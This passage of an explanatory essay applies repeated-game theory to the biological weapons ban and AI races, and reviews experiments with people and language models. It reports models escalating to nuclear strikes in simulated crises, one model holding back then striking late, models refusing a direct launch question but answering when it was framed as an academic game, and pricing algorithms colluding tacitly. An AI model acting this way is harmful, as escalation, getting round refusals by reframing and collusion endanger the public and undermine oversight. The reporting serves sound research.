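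These judgments come from the US government, whose officials were wrong about Iraq's biological weapons before the 2003 invasion. In 2019, UNIDIR found no independently verified public report that any state was maintaining an offensive programme. The public record therefore establishes one enormous breach and makes several other suspicions plausible, but it does not establish widespread cheating.

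### Are the weapons worth having?

One explanation is that most states don't want biological weapons, so the temptation to cheat (T) is small. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, before there was a treaty banning them. American military officials saw little use for them on the battlefield or as a deterrent. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2007), an international law article on the treaty, quotes Nixon telling his staff, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Because the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, it had no need for a biological programme to match a rival's.

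Biological weapons may also harm their owner. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that they are easy to make but unpredictable, hard to use, and as likely to infect the attacker as the target. They have very rarely been used, although about 25 states have tried to develop them. Lewis counts only two small attacks, in a salad bar and a subway car, but this omits Japan's biological warfare in China before and during the Second World War and the anthrax letters sent to American senators in 2001.

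These disadvantages can change the game itself. Suppose that having biological weapons lowers a state's payoff by c points per round, because the weapons endanger its own people and would disgrace it if others found out. Building alone then yields 5 − c and mutual building yields 1 − c, while the other two payoffs stay at 3 and 0.

| Cost of having the weapons (c) | Best choice if the rival abstains | Best choice if the rival builds |
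|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Build | Build |
| Between 1 and 2 | Build | Abstain |
| Above 2 | Abstain | Abstain |

If c is above 2, states abstain without inspections or threats. If c is below 1, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation lasts only if a breach has at least a 25% chance of being discovered in time, even when c is close to 1. That is half the chance required in the original example, but it is still a lot to expect without inspectors.

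In the middle range, a state gains if it alone builds biological weapons, but its rival gains nothing by building them too. This resembles what happened between the Soviet Union and the United States. A state that cheats in this position has little reason to fear that others will respond in kind, so only some other penalty, such as sanctions, can deter it.

Stigma and the risk of infection affect c in different ways. A secret programme brings disgrace only if others discover it, so stigma may lead a state to hide its weapons better instead of giving them up. The risk of infection remains even if the programme stays secret, but it matters less to a state that expects never to use the weapons or believes it can protect its own people.

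A state with nuclear weapons loses little by giving up biological weapons, while a state without them might see biological weapons as a cheap deterrent. The 2007 article notes that parties to disarmament talks may care more about gaining an advantage over third parties than about competing with each other. The nuclear powers may have seen the ban partly as a way to deny weaker states a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. But this doesn't explain why the Soviet Union, which had thousands of nuclear weapons, still invested heavily in biological ones.

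### When members disagree about what counts as a breach

The treaty bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It doesn't say which types or what quantities. A state may grow a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine, and another may see the work as preparation for an attack.

*The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* calls the treaty fundamentally flawed and blames compromises that the great powers made to protect their own security. It cites legal scholars who use the prisoner's dilemma to argue that an important function of arms control agreements is to produce information, which lets each state make its restraint depend on the other's. Vague terms undermine this function, because two governments can know exactly what a laboratory does and still disagree about whether that work violates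 the treaty.

The article also warns against relying too heavily on the prisoner's dilemma, which one author it cites considers "oversold" as a model of the Cold War. If each side cares only about its lead over the other, there may be no agreement that both prefer to an arms race, however clear the terms.

Inspections can reveal little when honest defensive research often looks suspicious. Suppose 5% of states with defensive research also hide weapons work. If inspectors would see something suspicious in 90% of the dishonest programmes and 60% of the honest ones, a suspicious finding would raise the chance of a breach from 5% to only about 7%. If only 1% of honest programmes looked suspicious, the same finding would raise it to about 83%.

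Ambiguity makes cheating safer, so it can't explain why states comply. But it may help explain why the treaty has lasted, because members seldom have proof that would force them to act. False alarms can also do harm. Lewis gives the example of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which the United States bombed in 1998 after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was producing weapons.

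Ambiguity can also make states arm against threats that barely exist. Between the world wars, small groups in the most powerful countries concluded that potential enemies were interested in biological warfare. But according to a history that the 2007 article cites, biological warfare was at most a part-time concern of very small groups in most countries other than Japan.

### How to tell the explanations apart

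All these explanations are consistent with a treaty that has many members and few proven breaches. The table shows what evidence would favour each.

| Explanation | What it says about the model | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The weapons have little military value | T is close to R or below it | Military archives show that states had the means but little interest, and non-members abstain too |
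| Stigma and the risk of infection deter states | c is high | Cheating is more common among states that can keep secrets or protect their own people |
| Defensive research hides the truth | Signals of a breach are uninformative | Clearer rules lead to accusations that later prove correct |
| Cheating is common but unseen | T is above R and discovery is unlikely | Archives that open for unrelated reasons reveal many programmes |

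Archives are probably the best source of evidence. When a government falls for reasons unrelated to biological weapons, its files provide a fairer sample than countries that investigators already suspect. The collapse of the Soviet Union confirmed that it had run a huge programme. By contrast, American records from 1969 suggest real doubts about the weapons' value. Non-members are a less useful comparison because there are so few. According to *Biological Weapons Convention* on Kris Yotam's wiki, they include Egypt, Israel and Syria, which have fought wars with one another.

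On present evidence, a mix of explanations seems more likely than any single one. Most governments probably see little to gain from biological weapons, but a few have wanted them enough to cheat. If so, the treaty's survival is weak evidence that it could restrain a state that strongly wanted them.

### Cooperation among 190 states

A treaty between two countries can end when one of them cheats, but a treaty with many members would probably not last under that rule. Suppose each member independently has a 1% chance of having a government that will cheat whatever the others do. The chance that no member has such a government is 98% with two members but only 15% with 190. Members of the biological weapons ban therefore need a way to punish a cheater without giving up the ban themselves.

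Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, show how badly cooperation can fail if they have no such way. In their model, each player in a large population is either rational or a "bad apple" that always takes the same uncooperative action. Nobody knows in advance who the bad apples are.

The result depends on whether the uncooperative action is "population dominant". An action is population dominant if a player who takes it always earns more than the population average, by an amount proportional to the share of players who do something else. For example, suppose compliance lowers a state's own payoff by 1 and raises the other states' payoffs by a total of 3, spread evenly among them. If a share x of states comply, a compliant state gets about 3x − 1 and a cheat gets 3x. The average is 2x, so a cheat always gets x more than the average.

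The argument has three steps:

1. If many rational players cooperate, the bad apples earn clearly more than they do.
2. A rational player can imitate a bad apple from the start. In a large population this hardly changes what the others see, so the imitator earns almost as much as a real bad apple.
3. In equilibrium, imitation can't pay. Rational players and bad apples must therefore earn nearly the same, which is possible only if almost nobody cooperates.

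The second step is the reason better monitoring doesn't solve the problem. With 190 states and a 5% chance that each is a bad apple, the chance of exactly nine bad apples is 13.3% and of exactly ten is 12.7%, so one extra cheat doesn't stand out even if everyone sees every action. Patience doesn't help either, because the argument applies to whole strategies for the repeated game, however much players value the future.

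A punishment aimed only at the cheat can help. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that voluntary payments to cooperators are not enough, because a player who neither contributes nor pays still has an above-average payoff. Compulsory fines can work because they reduce the cheat's payoff to below the average. In the example above, a fine has to exceed 1 if discovery is certain and 20 if the chance of discovery is 5%.

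Cooperation also becomes possible when players interact in pairs and know whom they are facing, because they can defect against a player who cheats and keep cooperating with everyone else. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a partial converse of their main result for such cases, but they assume that everyone sees every action. The converse therefore gives little reason to expect a ban to last when states can hide the weapons.

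The biological weapons treaty meets some of the conditions under which cooperation fails. It has many members, and any of their governments might be set on cheating. Countries that cheat still get the treaty's main benefit, a world with fewer biological weapons. Other members could take that benefit away from a cheat by rearming, but this would endanger everyone else too.

The theorem's other conditions fit governments poorly. It describes what happens as the population grows without limit, and it assumes that all players look alike beforehand. Governments differ greatly in strength, and intelligence agencies suspect some of them far more than others. States can also cut off trade with a cheat or threaten it with force, which works much like a fine. This is hardest against the five permanent members of the Security Council, which can veto UN sanctions against themselves, as the Soviet Union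 could.

Most importantly, a state gains by cheating only if the weapons are worth having. If c is above 2 in the earlier table, cheating is a mistake and rational states have no reason to copy it. The theorem predicts almost universal cheating when its conditions hold, but nothing in the public record suggests cheating on that scale. The most likely reason is that most states have little to gain, although the ability to punish particular states may also matter.

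### What AI could change

AI could weaken the ban by making biological weapons cheaper to develop or less dangerous to their owner. In the earlier table, lowering c from 2.5 to 2.1 would change nothing, but lowering it to 1.9 would give a state a reason to build if its rival abstained. Lewis thinks AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design but doesn't remove the disincentives and practical difficulties of using them. If so, c may still be high enough to deter states from building them. But nobody has measured how close any government is to the threshold, and AI could enable more states to start a programme.

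Fear could affect the ban before any new capability does. In *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that the AI race between the United States and China could make each more suspicious of the other's biological research. Biological tools reveal almost nothing about their users' intentions, so China might see an American effort to dominate AI as a sign of hostile plans in biology too. This would lead to an arms race only if China thought biological weapons of its own were a useful response.

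AI might also improve detection. According to SIPRI, the United States invited other countries in 2025 to join an initiative to use AI to monitor compliance with the treaty. A system that analysed only public information would expose few military secrets, avoiding one of the main objections to inspections. But if cheating is rare, many of the system's alarms would be false. Suppose five of the 190 members have secret programmes, and the system flags 80% of the cheats and 5% of the others. It would flag about four cheats and nine honest states.

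Inspectors could use such a list to decide where to look, but the treaty has no inspectors. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, a research institute at the American National Defense University, adds that hostile actors could tamper with the monitoring system.

### The negotiations at the end of 2026

Members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. Procedural disputes stopped the group from adopting a final report in 2025. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the report's text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie. Agreement on individual paragraphs doesn't commit any member until the members accept the whole report.

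The working group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, so that the treaty's next review conference could adopt the recommendations in 2027. The proposals include a body to assess new science and another to promote peaceful cooperation.

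The plans for verification are much more modest. Members would set up another group to discuss verification, and in August they were still arguing over whether any arrangements it produced could be legally binding. A United Nations transcript records a compromise under which the group would discuss prohibited activities, quantities of agents and toxins, and equipment and means of delivery. Even if the December session succeeds, inspections will be years away, and the review conference after next is not due until 2032.

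The working group decides by consensus, so a single government can block the report. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States would not agree to several points. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another dispute, over export controls, between states that want easier access to biological technology for peaceful purposes and states that want to keep the right to refuse dangerous exports. Such access is one of the few benefits that members could withhold from a state that cheats, but a state that already has trouble getting it has less to lose.

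Lewis argues that every additional participant makes agreement harder and that the UN is the wrong place to begin talks on AI and biological weapons. A few major powers might find it easier to agree on inspections, but the inspections would cover only those powers. Guthrie reports that individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons in war. An attack is usually easier to detect than a hidden laboratory, so a stronger system for investigating alleged attacks could deter states from using biological weapons even if it couldn't prevent their production.

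## Do people and AI models play these games as predicted?

Researchers have only a few arms rivalries to study, and nobody can rerun one with different payoffs. In a laboratory, they can set the payoffs and the chance of another round, then watch hundreds of pairs play for money. They have also begun to use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as players.

### What people do in the laboratory

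Experimenters usually let a computer decide after each round whether the game continues, so the chance of another round serves as the discount factor δ. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 15 studies of the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. Each person played several complete games, which gave them time to learn.

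The table shows the predicted share of players who cooperate in the first round of a game, calculated by applying their estimates to the running example's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| | No further round | 50% chance of another round | 90% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First game** | 43% | 51% | 58% |
| **Seventh game** | 20% | 43% | 63% |
| **Fifteenth game** | 10% | 43% | 75% |

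Beginners respond only weakly to the prospect of future rounds, while experienced players respond strongly. This explains why early researchers doubted that repetition mattered much. In a 1978 experiment, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had people play one game at each probability of another round. Cooperation rose only from 19% to 36% when that probability went from about 10% to about 90%.

In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, people cooperated more in games that ended at random than in games with a fixed number of rounds, even though the expected length was the same.

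As predicted, people cooperate more when the payoffs and δ allow a cooperative equilibrium. By the seventh game, 49% of players cooperated in the first round when such an equilibrium existed, and 14% did when it didn't. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* likewise found that cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience if no equilibrium supported it. But about half of players didn't cooperate in the first round even when a cooperative equilibrium existed, so people won't necessarily cooperate wherever the folk theorem allows it.

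A stricter condition, called risk dominance, predicts behaviour better. Cooperation is risk dominant if grim trigger is the best choice for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to use grim trigger or always defect. This requires

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S),

which is 0.6 with the running payoffs, compared with 0.5 for an equilibrium. By the fifteenth game, 63% of players cooperated at the start where cooperation was risk dominant and 20% where it wasn't. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in a single round.

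This makes slow detection more damaging than the equilibrium condition implies. A government with a δ of 0.9 per year could keep an agreement in equilibrium even if cheating took six years to detect, but cooperation is risk dominant only if detection takes four years or less.

Even risk dominance doesn't guarantee cooperation. The pooled data include three sets of payoffs with a 90% chance of another round, and cooperation was risk dominant in all of them. In the seventh game, first-round cooperation was 87%, 70% and 30% across the three sets. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that cooperation rises as players need less trust to make it worthwhile. In the running example at δ = 0.9, cooperating is worthwhile if a player believes the chance of facing a cooperator is just above one in seventeen, so the models' optimistic predictions for that case have some experimental support.

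Most people seem to use simple strategies, though theorists can imagine endless others. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, researchers who infer strategies from people's choices most often find always cooperating, always defecting, and rules like tit for tat.

### A race between two companies

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested whether people behave this way in a technology race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of online participants played rival companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds.

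The payoffs per round were the same as in Han and colleagues' original race model without monitoring. The winner also received a prize of 100 points (£2), which tied players split. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

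Without the risk of a setback, this game would be Deadlock, since both players earn more per round when both are unsafe. That risk changes the game over the whole race. The table gives expected totals over nine rounds when each player sticks to one choice.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
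| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

Both players do better if both work safely once the maximum risk exceeds 13.2%. Mutual safety becomes an equilibrium at 51.5%, and mutual unsafe work stops being one at 92.1%. Between those two levels, both are equilibria and the race is a stag hunt. At a risk of 60%, a player should work safely only if the chance that the rival will do so is above about 68%, while at a risk of 90%, a 3% chance is enough. A player who understood the payoffs should therefore have been far more willing to work safely at 90% than at 60%.

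Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance a prediction that people would make more safe choices at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. From the second round on, people in both groups chose unsafe work 56% of the time. The researchers had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often they chose unsafe work, but found no clear effect.

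The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose unsafe work 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not after adjusting for other factors. The groups also differed in ways other than risk. The researchers recruited the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

### Did players respond to each other?

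After finding little effect of risk, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They hadn't planned these analyses in advance, so the results need confirmation in a new experiment.

A rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose unsafe work. In a logistic regression that included both players' last moves, their positions and the player's first move, a rival's unsafe choice had a coefficient of 0.83. This would raise the chance of unsafe work from 50% to about 70% for a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option. The coefficient was 0.61 in a fuller model in which the effects could depend on one another. People who began with an unsafe choice were somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later, but the coefficient for this in the fuller model, 0.22, fell just short of statistical significance.

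This looks like the reciprocity that tit for tat assumes, but part of it may come from differences between pairs. If some pairs are more reckless than others, each player's unsafe choices will tend to follow the other's even if neither is responding to the other. The regression that the researchers had planned in advance gives each pair its own baseline, and the coefficient for the rival's last move then falls to 0.28 and is no longer clearly different from zero. However, the baselines may also remove some real reciprocity from the estimate, since players who copy each other from the start will end up with similar records.

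The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe work is weaker than the title implies. In the fuller model, the effect of a player's position depends on what both players did in the previous round. Adding up the published coefficients gives the following changes for each step a player is ahead. A negative number means leaders choose unsafe work less often and laggards more often.

| Previous round | Change in the log-odds of unsafe work |
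|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.30 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −0.08 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +0.17 |
| Both unsafe | +0.21 |

Players who were behind were significantly more likely to choose unsafe work only after a round in which both players had been safe, and even that result was barely significant (p = 0.048). After a round in which both had been unsafe, the estimates suggest they were less likely to do so. In a simpler model without these interactions, position has no significant effect.

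The researchers also fitted an evolutionary model in which players imitate others who earn more. Players use one of four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, tit for tat, or suspicious tit for tat, which starts unsafe. When higher earnings strongly influence whom players imitate, the model predicts that always unsafe will dominate below a risk of about 20%, suspicious tit for tat between 20% and 60%, and tit for tat above that. The model therefore predicts that almost all choices at a 90% risk will be safe, but most of the participants' choices were unsafe.

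Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation much noisier to match the data. In the best-fitting model, a player comparing two strategies whose payoffs differ by 10 points picks the better one only about 52% of the time. This model reproduces the small difference in behavior between the two higher risk levels and the larger gap between those and the lowest. The fit suggests that people learned slowly or made many mistakes, and it is weak evidence that they worked out the strategic logic of the race.

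The game's prediction for high risk is also hard to apply to AI, because only the winner of the race risks a setback. At a 90% risk, a tit-for-tat player facing an unsafe rival falls half a step behind, loses the race and keeps about 17 points, while the winner expects only about 12. Deliberately losing is therefore the safer plan in the game, but it would not protect the loser in an AI disaster that harmed everyone.

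Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their race was short and simple, had only two players and left out harm to others. They also note that every participant had a rival. Without a comparison group of participants who each developed technology alone, the experiment can't establish how much of the unsafe work was due to competition.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead fictional nuclear powers against each other in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announced intention.

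No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When one side made a nuclear-level move, including threats and displays, the opponent reduced its aggression only 25% of the time.

Under the game's rules, the models had almost nothing to gain from cooperating. After each turn, the side that had acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was the other's loss, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. A concession would have brought a model closer to defeat with nothing in return, so the absence of concessions is weak evidence of how these models would treat an arms agreement that benefited both sides.

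The differences between models are more informative because all three played under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In four games without a deadline against other models, it sometimes went further but was still usually restrained, and it lost all four. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and its typical peak of aggression rose from nuclear posturing to threatening all-out nuclear attack. In one game, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear strike on the 19th.

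That change resembles the collapse of cooperation before a known last round. But the deadlines came with different crisis stories, and Payne notes that the study can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. With so few games, one unusual game can also change the percentages a lot.

Payne also describes an earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros that used the repeated prisoner's dilemma itself. Older models from the same three companies made nearly 32,000 decisions in evolutionary tournaments. OpenAI's models cooperated readily and did badly in hostile populations, Google's exploited cooperators and punished defectors, and Anthropic's were more flexible. A model's training therefore seems to affect how it plays, much as a government's leadership can, so payoffs alone probably aren't enough to predict its choices.

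### How much do the questions shape the answers?

The same model can look reckless or cautious depending on the test. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 expert-written scenarios. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and four Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3). Each scenario required a single decision, and no opponent responded.

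In the benchmark's crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. Payne's players made about 16 decisions per game. If each decision had carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, a player would have used nuclear weapons in about 28% of games, but GPT-5.2 did so in 64% of its games and Claude Sonnet 4 in 86%. The two studies used slightly different model versions, but the active opponent and the rules that reward aggression in Payne's games probably explain more of the gap.

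The benchmark also includes 25 scenarios about whether to cooperate with an arms control agreement. ERNIE recommended cooperating 59% of the time, GPT-5.2 56%, Gemini 31% and GLM 28%. These figures are less informative because the models could only accept or refuse, while the theory of repeated games recommends conditional cooperation. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject both options. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14.

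Many of the answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for 43% of the crisis questions and 65% of the arms control questions. On the arms control questions, Llama chose the second option listed about 65% of the time, although the options were in random order.

The models also recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when North Korea was deciding (31% of crisis answers, averaged across the models) than when the United States was (10%). The scenarios were otherwise identical, but some of this gap could reflect real strategic differences between the two countries. Adding sentences about threats to national survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike changed the rate by at most eight percentage points for any model.

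Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests nine models in a game where only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them wins. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

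Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same games as the AI models. Both cite a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared people and language models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than national security experts and responded strongly to how the researchers described the situation. Those models are now more than two years old.

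### When do reasoning agents reach an equilibrium?

If models' answers are this changeable, it is unclear whether they would settle into a stable pattern with each other. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, gives two conditions under which they would. Each agent must learn its opponents' strategies from their past moves, and its own plan must be close to the best response to what it has learned, at least in the situations that actually arise. Such agents eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

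In Kang's proof, an agent draws one guess about its opponent's strategy, with more likely guesses drawn more often, and responds to that guess. Earlier theorems assumed that players calculated perfectly and always chose the best response to everything they believed. That assumption describes language models poorly because their answers are partly random.

Whether agents cooperate depends heavily on how far ahead they look. Agents that predict only their opponent's next move and respond to it reach an equilibrium of the single round, which in a prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. The threat of later punishment can give an agent a reason to cooperate only if the agent compares whole plans for the future.

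Kang tested these predictions by having Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, play five games against copies of itself, including the prisoner's dilemma. The results matched the theory. But copies of one model are a favourable case, because the theorem requires agents to give some initial weight to the strategy their opponent actually uses. An agent facing another company's model or a human government may never consider that strategy. The theorem also assumes that everyone sees every move, so it doesn't cover hidden laboratories or secret training runs.

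Two agents could satisfy every condition of the theorem and still settle into a permanent arms race, because constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The theorem gives a reason to expect AI agents to become predictable to each other, but not to show restraint.

Cooperation between software agents can also harm outsiders. Kang cites research in which pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level without communicating, and a study that linked such software to higher profit margins in concentrated markets. These algorithms can detect a rival's price cut and respond to it quickly, and repeated games favour cooperation under those conditions. The higher prices harm customers, much as the public would be harmed if AI developers cooperated on a profitable but dangerous schedule.

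None of these studies includes the models that the leading companies released in the autumn of 2026. Payne notes that newer versions may behave differently and says some follow-up work has begun. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the exact versions they tested.

### What carries over to governments and firms?

Experience may be the largest difference between the laboratory and real rivalries. People responded strongly to the chance of another round only after playing several complete games. A government gets only one nuclear rivalry with a given opponent, so its experience is like that of a player in the first game, where a long future raised predicted cooperation only from 43% to 58%. Historians, analysts and years to think may partly make up for a government's lack of practice. AI companies get more practice because they compete over many products, but none has been through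 a race for a decisive breakthrough.

The stakes in these experiments are also far lower than in decisions that could destroy a country. Multiplying all the payoffs has had no measurable effect on cooperation, but experimenters pay small sums, so this is little evidence about how leaders would act. Fear could make them more careful than someone playing for £2, or more willing to strike first. The language models were instructed to win but otherwise had nothing at stake.

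Governments and companies also decide in groups, whereas each person or model in these experiments chose alone. Suppose each of nine officials has an independent 60% chance of favouring restraint. A majority will favour it about 73% of the time, but if any one official can block it, restraint will be chosen only 1% of the time. Individual cooperation rates therefore aren't enough to predict what a cabinet or board will do, because that also depends on how it makes decisions.

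The results for language models are more relevant to advising leaders than to commanding nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but models may still shape the options that leaders see. In the benchmark, repeating the same crisis question produced both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations 24% of the time. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could sometimes get it by asking again. The benchmark doesn't test how much such advice would change a leader's decision.

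Framing affects both people and models, and it is the easiest of these influences to control. Fernández Domingos and Han told participants that they were competing for supremacy, and some of Payne's scenarios told models that an opportunity might not come again. A ministry may get more aggressive recommendations if it describes AI development to its advisers as a race with a deadline than if it describes it as a long relationship with a rival. The ministry could check for this effect by asking the same question both ways, several times, before relying on the answer.
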